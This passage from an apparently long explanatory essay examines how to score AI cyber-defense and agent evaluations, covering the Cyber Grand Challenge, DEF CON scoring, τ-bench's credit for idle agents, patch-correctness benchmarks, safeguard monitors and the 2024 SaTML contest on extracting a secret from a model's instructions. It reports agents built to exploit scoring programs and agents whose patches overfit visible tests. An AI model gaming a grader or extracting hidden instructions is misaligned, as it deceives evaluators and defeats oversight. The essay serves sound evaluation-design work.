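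Multiplying gives 0.59 for the stricter safeguard and 0.88 for the other, but it still involves the same judgment, because it treats a percentage point of harm prevented much like a percentage point of work done. Raising the share of harmful actions stopped from 99% to 99.9% increases the product by less than 1%, although it cuts the harm that gets through by 90%. For rare, serious failures, a better rule is to set a maximum acceptable rate first and then compare the useful work done by the safeguards that meet it.

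A scoring rule can influence what entrants do only if they know it. The Cyber Grand Challenge organizers did not tell teams exactly how they would measure performance, partly to prevent teams from gaming the measurement. Instead, teams could submit programs to practice events and see how they scored. Price and colleagues regret this because some teams inferred the wrong measure and designed their machines for it. In CAIBench, the standard instructions include a warning that the defending agent will lose points for failed checks, but they don't include the point values. An agent with only those instructions can't judge whether a risky repair is worthwhile, so its score depends partly on whether its habits happen to suit those values.

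### Zero-sum flags

DEF CON's contest has used a scoring rule that moves points between teams without creating new ones. *Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2016), a talk by one of the contest's organizers at the time, describes a finite supply of flags. In a game with *N* teams, a team whose service was exploited could lose up to *N* − 1 flags for that service in a round, and the successful attackers split them. A team whose service was down lost 2(*N* − 1) flags. With 15 teams, that is up to 14 flags for a theft and 28 for downtime.

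The penalty for downtime is higher because other teams also can't steal from a service that is down. In the three-team example at the start, Birch lost its flag and Cedar's hurried patch broke its service, and both scored zero. Under DEF CON's rule, Birch would have lost up to 2 flags and Cedar 4, so Cedar would have done better to leave the flaw alone. Splitting the stolen flags also rewards finding flaws that others miss. The only team to find a flaw can take all 14 flags from each victim, but if seven teams have found it, they get two each.

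Because the supply of points is fixed, the average score is the same whether the teams are beginners or the best in the world. If every team became twice as skilled, the scores might not change. A model that plays against copies of itself would break even on average no matter how capable it is. If a model's score rises from one year to the next, the model may have improved or may just have met weaker opponents. An evaluator therefore can't determine from a zero-sum score whether a model has become dangerous.

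A head-to-head score can separate entrants that are all very good. A cyber range stops distinguishing between models once they all reach the end, but two models competing for flags will still produce a winner if one is better. Evaluators can recover some of the score's absolute meaning by entering the same opponent every time, such as an older model with unchanged tools, and reporting the score against it separately. This works until new models beat that opponent in nearly every round.

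### Benchmarks that give credit for nothing

The Cyber Grand Challenge organizers at least knew what an idle entrant would score, but builders of AI benchmarks have often not checked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. One check is whether the builders report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, passed this check, because its builders had reported the results of a plain search engine.

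The most striking case was τ-bench, made by the company Sierra, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or an online shop. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The agent should turn down some requests, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the scoring program checked only that the company's records were unchanged, so an agent that never read the request passed. Another agent, which dumped the entire database into its answer, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks only required the answer to contain a certain piece of text.

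Repeating the tasks does not expose the problem. A common reliability test counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. Real agents score lower under that stricter standard, but the idle agent stays at 38% because it does the same thing every time.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, shows how this can distort published results. GPT-5 passed 30% of the 50 airline tasks, o3 passed 20% and GPT-4.1 passed 16%, all below the idle agent. These models were plainly no worse at customer service than an agent that ignores the customer, but they tried to help and sometimes changed records they should have left alone.

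Higher scores are also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, or 27 of the 50 tasks. The idle agent passed 38%, or 19 tasks, so the other 31 require an agent to do something. Claude passed between 8 of those 31 (26%), if it also passed all 19 of the idle agent's tasks, and 27 (87%), if it passed none of the 19. The popular correction of subtracting the idle agent's score and rescaling, (54 − 38) / (100 − 38), gives 26% because it relies on the unstated assumption that the agent passed everything the idle agent did. Reporting the two kinds of task separately avoids this assumption.

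Zhu and colleagues found a milder version of the fault in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. For tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", the language model grading them accepted an empty reply, and an idle agent passed 4.4% of all tasks.

The clearest example of a repair is in CVE-Bench, a test Zhu helped build of whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The scoring program searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query. This flaw had inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. The team fixed it and also closed a shortcut that let agents contact a supposedly forbidden server directly. They had become suspicious of that part of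 the test because agents consistently passed it in trial runs.

The record for τ-bench is less clear. *SABER* (2025) presents a version of the airline and retail tasks with annotation errors fixed and contradictory policies clarified. Princeton HAL, the group behind the leaderboard, warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, and now offers a cleaned set of 26. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement reports fixes to wrong expected actions and tighter criteria in the old tasks. It doesn't mention credit for doing nothing or give an idle agent's score, so it doesn't show how much of the 38% remains.

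This matters because the tasks are still in use. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to AI models hosted by various providers, uses a later version of the airline tasks to compare those providers, and chose them for their "high floor". In November 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, with 80%. If some tasks still reward inaction, a provider whose servers returned nothing would get credit for them.

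Zhu and colleagues' findings apply only to the versions of the ten benchmarks they tested, but similar faults keep appearing. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit scoring programs got 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. Most of its methods took some ingenuity, but *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that FieldWorkArena's scoring program did not check whether answers were correct. A random answer should therefore have scored as well as the agent's.

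### Attacking one's own rule

Price and colleagues advise organizers to look for weaknesses in their own scoring rule by imagining teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or play in a balanced or random way. This exercise led them to revise the Cyber Grand Challenge rule several times, and it produced both the requirement to stop at least one reference attack and the large penalty for replacing a program.

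Designers of an AI evaluation can go further and build the entrants, since each takes only a few lines of code. Four are enough to catch most crude faults.

| Agent | How to build it | What it should score | Likely fault if it scores more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Ends the run immediately | Zero | Tasks give credit for leaving things as they are |
| Only attacks | Runs an attack known to work and never touches its own service | Attack points, but none for defense | Defense points depend on opponents being weak |
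| Refuses everything | Blocks every request to its service, or declines every instruction | Zero | Availability counts for too little |
| Acts at random | Runs random commands and submits random answers | The rate expected from chance | Answers are easy to guess, or failed attempts are free |

The evaluator should write down the expected scores before running the agents, because it is easy to justify a surprising score afterwards. The evaluator should then score the agents with the same software used for the real entrants. Working out the scores on paper, as the Cyber Grand Challenge organizers did, tests the formula but not the program that implements it, and CVE-Bench's faults were in the program. The random agent should be run many times, since a single run could score zero by luck.

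If the test has live opponents, each of the four agents should play against an idle opponent and a strong one. Doing nothing in the Cyber Grand Challenge final earned 2 points per round against an opponent that never attacked successfully and 1 point against an opponent that always did. The organizers knew both numbers, but they could not know how often the finalists' attacks would succeed, and the balance between attack and defense depended on that rate. When a trivial agent's score varies this much with the opponent, the evaluator should add some attacks that do not depend on the other entrants.

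Control evaluations need the same agents on both sides. If the model playing the attacker does nothing, any safeguard looks perfect. A safeguard that blocks every action stops every attack but also stops all the useful work, and one that blocks 5% of actions at random stops about 5% of each. A monitor that judges each action adds something only if it stops more attacks than random blocking does at the same blocking rate.

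When a trivial agent scores too high, the list of tasks it passed is more informative than its total score. In τ-bench, that list would have pointed to the tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. These tasks should stay in the benchmark, because a good agent has to refuse some requests. One fix is to require a reply that shows the agent looked up the ticket and found that it was non-refundable. Another is to pair each task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that always refuses or always grants the refund then scores zero, but one that flips a coin still passes a quarter of the pairs on average.

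The same method works for defense. An evaluator can include some services with no flaw, so that an agent has to decide whether a repair is needed. The evaluator can then pair each one with a flawed version, so that an agent earns nothing by leaving everything alone.

Each fix can create a new loophole, so the four agents should run again after every change to the tasks, the weights or the length of the test. They use hardly any tokens, so rerunning them costs very little compared with testing a real model. Their final scores belong in the same table as the models' scores, so that readers can tell when a model scoring 30% has done worse than an idle agent scoring 38%.

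## Checking that a defended service still works

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, as Price and colleagues point out, so a failed attack proves little until someone has checked whether the service still works. A complete shutdown is easy to spot. It is harder to notice a repair that leaves the service running but breaks one feature, slows everything down or loses users' data.

### What a checker does

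In the three-team example, the checker logged in like any other user and read the flag back from that user's status. If an opponent submits the flag, the service is insecure, and if the checker can't retrieve it, the service has lost a user's data. Checkers usually ask for flags from a few earlier rounds as well, because attackers can still submit those. Otherwise a team could protect its flags by wiping the database every two minutes.

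The checker has to vary the inputs when it tests the service's other functions. If it always searched for the same user, a team could replace the search function with a stored answer.

Many contests grade the result instead of reporting a plain pass or fail. The names vary, but the states are roughly these:

| Result | What happened | Example on the social network |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Every test passed | The checker logs in, reads its status and finds another user |
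| Flag missing | The service runs but has lost an earlier flag | A repair emptied the table of statuses |
| Partly working | The service answers, but a function gives wrong results | Search finds nobody |
| Down | The checker can't get a usable connection | The server refuses all connections |
| Checker error | The organizers' own program failed | The checker crashed before logging in |

When a service only partly works, players call its state "mumble". Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran 20-minute matches between AI agents, and services often fell into that state or went down completely.

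After Cedar's hurried patch, users could log in but couldn't see any status. From a graded result, Cedar's players would learn that the server was up and the fault was in one function. This is just as useful to an evaluator, because a model that breaks one feature per repair has a different weakness from one that takes down the whole server.

The "checker error" state protects teams from the organizers' mistakes. If the checker crashes, nobody knows whether the service was working, and counting the round as downtime would punish the team for the organizers' fault. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. The researchers planned 50 runs of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used 45. They left out two runs with faults in the tests and three with no score instead of counting them as zeros. Leaving runs out is also risky,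 because an agent might cause such a fault by wrecking the machine it was supposed to repair. Evaluators should publish how many runs they dropped and why.

### How much slower a service may become

The Cyber Grand Challenge had no human customers, so each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with a way to check the response. A repaired program's functionality was the number of tests it passed compared with the number the original passed.

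The organizers also measured performance, because many effective security products never catch on if they slow everything down. For the 2015 qualifier, they compared each repaired program's processor time, memory use and file size with the original's. The program's overhead was the largest of the three increases, after the increase in file size was divided by four. For example, a repair that used 8% more processor time and 30% more memory, and made the file 60% bigger, would have an overhead of 30%, because the file size increase would count as only 15%.

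An overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and an overhead of 100% reduced the performance score to zero. For the final, the organizers lowered the penalty-free limit to 5% to match what the industry expects of a security product it can readily adopt. Between the penalty-free limit and 100%, the score fell more than proportionally as overhead rose, which helped to separate the best teams.

The availability score was the lower of the functionality and performance scores. This rule is simple and strict, but if a repair has a performance score of 0.6, the team loses nothing by also breaking features until functionality drops to 0.6. Multiplying the two scores, or reporting them separately, would have exposed both faults.

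Performance limits can also discourage entrants from using a legitimate defense. In the final, machines could install network filters that inspected incoming traffic. The organizers added elapsed time to the performance measure to capture the delay this caused, though the timing turned out to be noisy. They had expected teams to move a lot of work into the filters, but most teams used none, and some said afterwards that they feared a penalty they couldn't predict.

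A low availability score doesn't show what caused it, either. One finalist's machine restored the original program whenever its repair appeared to perform badly. It discarded some perfect repairs this way, because an unrelated service on the same computer was using too much of the processor and slowing the repaired program down. An AI agent that relies on the same kind of feedback could make the same mistake, so each service should run on its own machine or have a guaranteed share of the processor.

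### Padding and generic defenses

Some repairs correct one flaw, for example by checking the length of one input. Others add general protection to the whole program, which makes many kinds of flaws harder to exploit. The Cyber Grand Challenge organizers wanted machines that corrected flaws, and thought that heavy use of general protection would not advance the field. But they had also decided not to favor any method, so they allowed general protection and relied on the extra time and memory it required to discourage its use.

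The test programs were too small for this to work as planned. Some used so little memory that one extra page, the smallest block a computer allocates, could reduce availability to zero. The organizers therefore padded every program with an embedded PDF file and a calculation that ran over it, both unrelated to the service.

Suppose a service needs 4 pages of memory and a defense needs another 4. The overhead is 100%, so the score is zero. With 96 pages of padding, the original service uses 100 pages and the same defense adds only 4%, which is within even the stricter allowance. But a team that deletes the padding first can install a 96-page defense without using more memory than the padded original.

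Teams could discover this during the practice period before the final. Many of their replacement programs used far less memory or processor time than the originals, and teams could add generic defenses without a significant penalty. Price and colleagues conclude that limits on availability can't force teams to make targeted repairs to small programs.

For an AI evaluation, the easy part of the fix is removing anything unnecessary from the original program before measuring it and setting the allowance as a percentage or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. The evaluator also has to decide whether the kind of repair matters. A website owner benefits from general protection if it works and customers don't notice it. But if the claim is that a model can find and understand a flaw, the evaluator has to test that directly, perhaps by asking for a proof of vulnerability along with the repair.

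### Checking 1,425 services per team

Locked Shields, the NATO defense exercise, shows how to check defended services at scale on realistic systems. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the 2018 edition. Each of 22 teams defended 140 machines with 1,425 monitored services, and the scoring system tested every service at least once a minute, making about 34 million checks over two eight-hour days. A team could earn up to 20,000 points for availability, which was about a third of all the points it could earn and roughly as many as it could lose to successful attacks.

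The system used Nagios, ordinary monitoring software that reports each service as OK, warning, critical or unknown. The organizers' computers started every test. Companies often let their servers monitor themselves and send in the results, but defenders in a competition would have a reason to forge those reports. Some tests came from inside a team's network and others from outside, because a firewall can cut off one group of users but not the other. The organizers also disguised the tests so that defenses could not single them out.

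Over the years, organizers had to make their checks more thorough. Some teams ran a small program that answered any incoming connection, which was enough to pass a check that only tried to connect. Others replaced a website with a static copy that looked normal but had no database behind it. In response, the organizers wrote scripts that control a real web browser. On an online shop, such a script logs in, browses, puts a few items in the cart and checks out. It then confirms that the purchase appears in the customer's order history, a step that a static copy can't pass. However, long scripts are hard to debug and sometimes report a working site as broken.

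The points for a service depended on its weight *W* and its uptime *U*, the share of time it worked:

points = *W*ᵁ

A service with a weight of 1,000 earned 1,000 points for perfect uptime and 993 for 99.9%, which allows about one minute of downtime in 16 hours. At 90% it earned only 501. Pihelgas defends this steep penalty on the grounds that companies commonly expect 99.9% or better from important systems. (The first half hour didn't count, so teams could make repairs without losing points.)

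The same formula gives teams an odd incentive to concentrate downtime in one service. Two such services earn 1,002 points together if each is down for 10% of the time, but 1,251 if one is down for 20% and the other never fails. And a service that has already been down for half of the exercise can earn at most 32 points, so a busy team might reasonably abandon it. The formula may suit an exercise meant to teach defenders to prevent any outage. But an evaluator should publish the uptimes themselves, because a model may score half as many points as another even though its service was down for only a tenth of the time.

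### AI agents in 23 matches

*Cybersecurity AI* shows how much the definition of a successful defense can change a result. It describes 23 attack-defense matches run in 2025 on a Hack The Box platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. The defender had full administrator access to its own team's machine, while the attacker had only the address of the opponent's. The matches used 20 different machines, three of them twice.

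With two teams per match, the researchers had 46 results for each measure:

| What the team achieved | Teams | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% |
| Found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% | 46.5–73.6% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% |
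| Did both, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |

When any patch counted as a successful defense, defense succeeded nearly twice as often as attack, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The advantage disappeared when the service also had to stay up. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost availability at some point. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins.

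The match results suggest that patches weren't the only cause of lost availability, since seven of the 21 teams that patched nothing also lost availability. Twelve matches were draws. In ten of the other eleven, the team with the better uptime won because both teams had the same number of points for flags, usually zero. Only one team won by capturing more flags.

The researchers describe attack and working defense as nearly equal, but the data are too imprecise to show that. Break-ins were 4.3 percentage points more common than patches that kept the service fully available, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from 22 points in favor of attack to 14 in favor of defense, so the results are consistent with a large advantage for either side. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the 46 teams as independent. Two teams on the same machine face the same flaws, and in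 16 of the 23 matches either both teams patched something or neither did.

The measures also differ in difficulty. A defender had full access to the machine and succeeded by fixing one flaw, while an attacker had to find a way in from outside. The strictest measure depends partly on the opponent's skill, because a team got credit for keeping attackers out even if the attacking agent was weak. Nobody had a complete list of the machines' flaws, so the researchers often couldn't tell a good defense from a poor attack.

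People also had to step in when agents lost focus or couldn't set up a connection to a machine they had broken into, so the agents weren't fully autonomous. Limits on the use of the model slowed them down, and 15 minutes was short for an attack with several stages. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software in the test, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it. The results cover only one model, which newer ones have long overtaken, so the rates are likely to go out of date sooner than the finding about how to score a defense.

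Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat its matches. The 2026 study by Heldt and colleagues is a close counterpart, although most of it uses separate attack and repair tasks instead of live matches. They tested seven AI systems on flaws without public solutions in five software environments. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a repair had to preserve the program's functions. The systems scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. In two of those three, no system earned any points for repair.

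Which role scored higher also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. These numbers can't establish which side AI helps more, because there were so few environments and the two roles had different criteria, but they are a good reason to distrust any single answer.

### How often a patch breaks the program

Benchmarks for AI-written patches give a better estimate of how often a repair stops an attack but breaks the program's normal behavior. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 tasks in which they had to repair the flaw that made a program crash on a particular input. Many earlier tests only ran that input again and counted the repair as successful if the program no longer crashed.

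The researchers first prepared a correct repair for each flaw. They then used fuzzing, a technique that automatically generates huge numbers of unusual inputs. They used the inputs that crashed only the flawed program as extra attacks, and those that crashed neither the flawed program nor the correctly repaired one as tests of ordinary behavior. The agent's version had to produce the same output on these tests as the correctly repaired program, and it also had to pass the software project's own tests.

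| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops the extra attacks too | Also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, about three in ten of the patches that stopped every attack still failed the behavior tests (1 − 45.3/65.9). The ranking also changed, with GPT-5 stopping far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash did but producing slightly fewer correct repairs.

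One agent dealt with a crash in a network analysis tool by deleting the block of code that extracted information from encrypted connections. Another rewrote a loop in a program that reads 3D models, which stopped the crash but made the program return the wrong number of faces. Other patches rejected valid inputs along with the dangerous ones.

The figure of three in ten comes from flaws that are harder than usual to repair well, because Shen and colleagues chose ones whose cause lies far from where the program crashes. Some of the failing patches didn't break anything that had worked before, but left in place wrong behavior that a proper repair would have corrected. Still, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which between 16% and 38% of patches by two AI systems were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

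Newer models may do better. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks in November. A patch passed only if it blocked the attacks and the program still passed its functional tests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts. This result isn't comparable with PatchBench because the agent had to find the flaws itself, without being given a crashing input. The paper doesn't report how many patches failed to block the attacks and how many failed the functional tests.

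In part of their study, Heldt and colleagues tested repairs to 209 publicly known memory flaws without checking whether the program's features still worked. A repair counted as successful if the program could still be built and the attack no longer worked. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 178 of the flaws, but an unknown number of those repairs may have removed the feature along with the flaw.

### Functional tests that an agent can't see

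A project's existing tests often miss the damage a patch does. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's range function makes a list of numbers between two limits, and it crashed if one limit was a number and the other an empty list. A cautious patch rejects any call in which either limit isn't text. This stops the crash and passes all the older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a number written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", and the patched function rejects that combination.

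PHP's developers added a test for this case when they fixed the flaw. Le and colleagues collected such tests for 112 real bugs and hid them from the agents. They found that models had become much better at stopping crashes but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. This result also calls for some caution, because a developer's test may require one design when another would be just as good.

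Hiding tests matters because an agent that can see them can write a patch that satisfies them and nothing else. This problem is older than language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, reports that researchers who used separate tests for evaluation found such overfitting even in patches by novice human programmers. It also describes an earlier setup for repairing PHP in which the patched PHP was used to help determine whether its own tests passed. A patch should therefore not be able to affect whatever runs the tests.

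Hidden tests must still be fair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require that an agent be able to infer every tested behavior from its instructions. They also replaced tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair.

Evaluators can also compare the patched program with an earlier version on many harmless inputs. *DeepDiff* (2026) uses the original, flawed program for this comparison. It gives the example of a patch that stopped the crash and passed the developers' tests but left the program unable to handle any valid name. This method doesn't require a correct repair, so a company can use it on its own software. However, it can reject a good patch that deliberately changes wrong behavior. Evaluators can usually prepare a correct repair, as Shen and colleagues did, and should compare patches against that instead.

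The tests themselves need testing before any agent runs. Heldt and colleagues include a version of the program that doesn't function, to make sure that their functional tests reject it. With three more versions, an evaluator can catch most serious faults:

| Version of the program | Security tests | Functional tests | Fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the flaw | Fail | Pass | The attack doesn't work, or the functional tests are wrong |
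| Correct repair | Pass | Pass | The task is impossible or the tests are too strict |
| A different correct repair | Pass | Pass | The tests demand one particular solution |
| A program that does nothing | Pass | Fail | The tests reward switching the service off |

### Legitimate work that a safeguard refuses or spoils

An evaluator can measure how much a safeguard reduces a model's useful work much as a checker tests a service, by mixing legitimate tasks with known correct results among the attacks. The evaluator should run each task several times with the safeguard and several times without it, because the model will fail some tasks anyway and only the difference between the two failure rates is due to the safeguard. The Cyber Grand Challenge similarly compared each repaired program with the original.

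Counting refusals misses the tasks that a safeguard makes worse or slower. Some safeguards pass a suspicious step to a weaker model or remove part of an answer, so the task finishes with a worse result. Others hold an action until a person approves it, which may take hours. Testers should therefore give each task a grade similar to a checker's: done as well as before, done badly or late, refused, or unknown because the test itself failed.

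The rate of wrong blocks per action can also be misleading. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and a programming task takes 200 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the task without a wrong block is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The agent may find another way after a block, so a better measure is how many tasks it completes correctly.

The choice of tasks is just as important. A safeguard against hacking is unlikely to interfere with a request to draft an email, so a test full of such requests would make almost any safeguard look harmless. The test should include plenty of legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as finding a flaw in order to repair it.

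Patching benchmarks differ in how they count requests that the model's provider blocks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count them as failures, while Heldt and colleagues leave them out of their comparison of cryptographic tasks. Suppose a provider blocks 20 of 100 repairs and the model gets 60 of the other 80 right. The success rate is 60% if the blocked repairs count as failures and 75% if they are left out. The lower figure is what a customer would experience, and the higher one is closer to what the model can do when it isn't blocked. If the evaluator reports the 20 blocked repairs separately, readers can also see how often the safeguard prevents repair work.

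## Choosing the attacks that test a defense

A checker can test whether a service works because the service's author knows what it should do, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to break it. Price and colleagues therefore treat security as relative to the attacks that someone has tried.

A defense's score can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network in which trained programs defend against a scripted attacker and lose points for the damage it does. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, made the attacker move faster and spend more of its time damaging machines it already controlled. The two standard defenders, unchanged, then lost about six times as many points (1,116 instead of 187, and 843 instead of 136). The same defender did better against both attackers, so the original attacker was enough to rank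 these two but not to show how much damage either would allow. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained an attacker on records of earlier attacks, and it worsened the scores of four defenders by 628% on average.

### Reference attacks and opponent attacks

A reference attack comes from the organizers and is the same for every entrant. An opponent attack is one that another entrant devises during the event.

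| | Reference attacks | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces them | Every entrant equally | Depends on who the opponents are and whom they target |
| Flaws they can expose | Those the organizers know about | Any that an opponent finds, including new ones in a repair |
| What happens after a repair | The attack stays the same | The opponent can study the repair and try again |
| What it means if none succeeds | The defense stopped these attacks | The defense held, or nobody attacked it well |

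The Cyber Grand Challenge allows a comparison because its qualifier used both kinds of attack, while its final used only opponents' attacks. In the qualifier, every repaired program faced at least one attack that worked on the original, so a good security score always meant that the repair had stopped an attack.

The organizers may have been right to expect that reference attacks would stop working in the final once machines replaced their programs. An attack only had to crash the program in the qualifier, but in the final it had to crash the program with exact values in two of the processor's registers, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. A small change to the program can defeat such a precise attack without fixing the flaw. But the reference attacks would presumably still have worked on any service that nobody had replaced.

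Opponents never broke 62 of the 82 challenge sets. These had flaws too, since each program's author had to supply a working attack for every flaw built into it. Most likely, opponents never had a working attack for most of the 62. Good repairs probably don't explain why they survived, because one finalist generally replaced a service only after a break-in, so a working attack against that finalist should have succeeded at least once.

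fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the final's published data to estimate what a machine that did nothing would have scored. It would have earned 258,500 points and come third of seven, which was worth $750,000. The official scores were 100 times the formula's result, so an idle machine earned 200 points per service per round, or 100 if an attack succeeded. Working backwards, somebody's attack succeeded on a service in only 259 of 1,422 cases, or about 18%.

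The estimate of the idle machine's score may be too low, because fuzyll assumed that any attack that worked on one machine would also have worked on the idle one. It could instead be too high if some attacks failed only because every target had already installed a patch, since the idle machine would have lost points to those attacks.

fuzyll attributes the result to the lack of organizers' attacks but still considers the design sound, because a machine needed both a repair and a working attack to do consistently well. That is a fair defense of the final as a contest. As a test of repair it was weak, since most repairs never faced an attack that could have failed because of them.

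The same problem appears in matches between AI agents. In one of the 23 matches in *Cybersecurity AI*, neither team found a flaw, repaired anything or broke in. Both received full marks for availability and drew 200–200, a score two excellent defenders might also have reached. The most common result was a draw in which neither side took a flag and all services stayed up.

### When it pays to patch in advance

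The final's scoring rule also made it hard to tell a poor defender from a sensible one. A team lost a service's points for one round, normally 2, when it replaced the service, but only 1 point for each round in which a rival successfully attacked it (assuming the service was fully available and the team made no successful attacks itself).

Suppose a machine has a working repair and would detect any break-in immediately. It can install the repair now or only after an attack succeeds. The table shows how many points each choice loses compared with a service that runs undisturbed.

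| | An attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in advance | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for a break-in | 3 (1 for the break-in, 2 for the replacement) | 0 |

Patching in advance therefore gains 1 point if an attack comes and loses 2 if none does. If the probability of an attack is *p*, it pays only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 2

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. Successful attacks of one's own don't change this threshold as long as their number stays the same, because they multiply every score in the table by the same factor.

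The threshold is lower if the machine reacts slowly. If an opponent exploits the service for *k* rounds before the replacement begins, patching in advance gains *k* points when an attack comes, and the threshold becomes 2 / (*k* + 2). This is one half when *k* is 2 and one third when *k* is 4.

In the final, opponents proved about 24% of the services vulnerable. At that rate, patching in advance would have improved a machine's score only if it would otherwise have left an exploited service alone for seven rounds or more. For a machine that would otherwise have reacted at once, each early patch lowered the score by about 1.3 points on average. This rate could not have been known beforehand, and patching early would have been right given a forecast of much stronger opponents.

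The finalist that replaced all but three of its services must have replaced at least 59 that no opponent proved vulnerable. If those services had been working normally, replacing them lost it about 11,800 official points, more than the 10,277 between second place and fourth. Its repairs may have been excellent, but its score mainly reflected the points it lost by making them. The finalist that usually waited for a break-in before replacing a service avoided most of these losses, but that is little evidence of how well it could repair a program.

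Timing doesn't show why a finalist patched a service either. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Scores as of this round*, an official record of a single round, lists three finalists as the first to prove a flaw in a certain service and three others as replacing that service. The list alone can't show whether the three that replaced it had noticed an attack or were patching everything anyway.

An AI agent that leaves a service unpatched may have missed the flaw, or found it and decided that a repair wasn't worth the downtime. To measure repair skill, an evaluator should ask the agent to repair every flawed service, then run reference attacks against each one. To measure judgment, the evaluator can deduct points for downtime, tell the agent how likely an attack is, and check whether it patches the right services.

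### The 2024 SaTML competition

An early competition on attacking and defending language models handled some of these problems well. It took place in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The flag was a secret six-character string in the model's instructions. Defenders could add their own instructions and filter the model's answers. Attackers chatted with the model to try to make it reveal the secret.

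Before the attacks began, the organizers tested whether each defense still let the model handle ordinary requests. They then accepted 44 of the 72 defenses that teams had submitted.

The attackers could then practice without limit on versions of the defenses with random secrets. For the scored attempts, each defense had one fixed secret, and a team could make ten guesses. A correct guess was worth 1,000 points if the team had used only one scored chat, and 50 fewer for each additional chat. The practice mattered because the most successful attackers first worked out how a defense operated. The defenders couldn't change their defenses during this phase, so every attacker faced the same ones. This also meant that the competition didn't test how well a team responds to an attack.

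All 44 defenses failed at least once. How weak they look depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Total | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairs of an attacking team and a defense it tried | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Defenses | 44 | 44 | 100% |

A company that reported only the first rate could make its defense look strong, even though a team that chose to attack a defense had about an even chance of breaking it. Testing was also uneven. The 65 attacking teams and 44 defenses made 2,860 possible pairs, and in fewer than half of them did the team attack the defense. The best defense was the one that the fewest teams broke, so a defense could also do well because fewer teams tried.

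The models in this competition were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now long out of date, and the only task was to protect a short string. The usefulness test is less dated. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks on an AI agent from 16 of 64 to 4, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 of 32 to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. Both results come from only two fixed attacks, so they show how much each guard reduces usefulness more reliably than how much protection it gives.

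### Testing old defenses with new attacks

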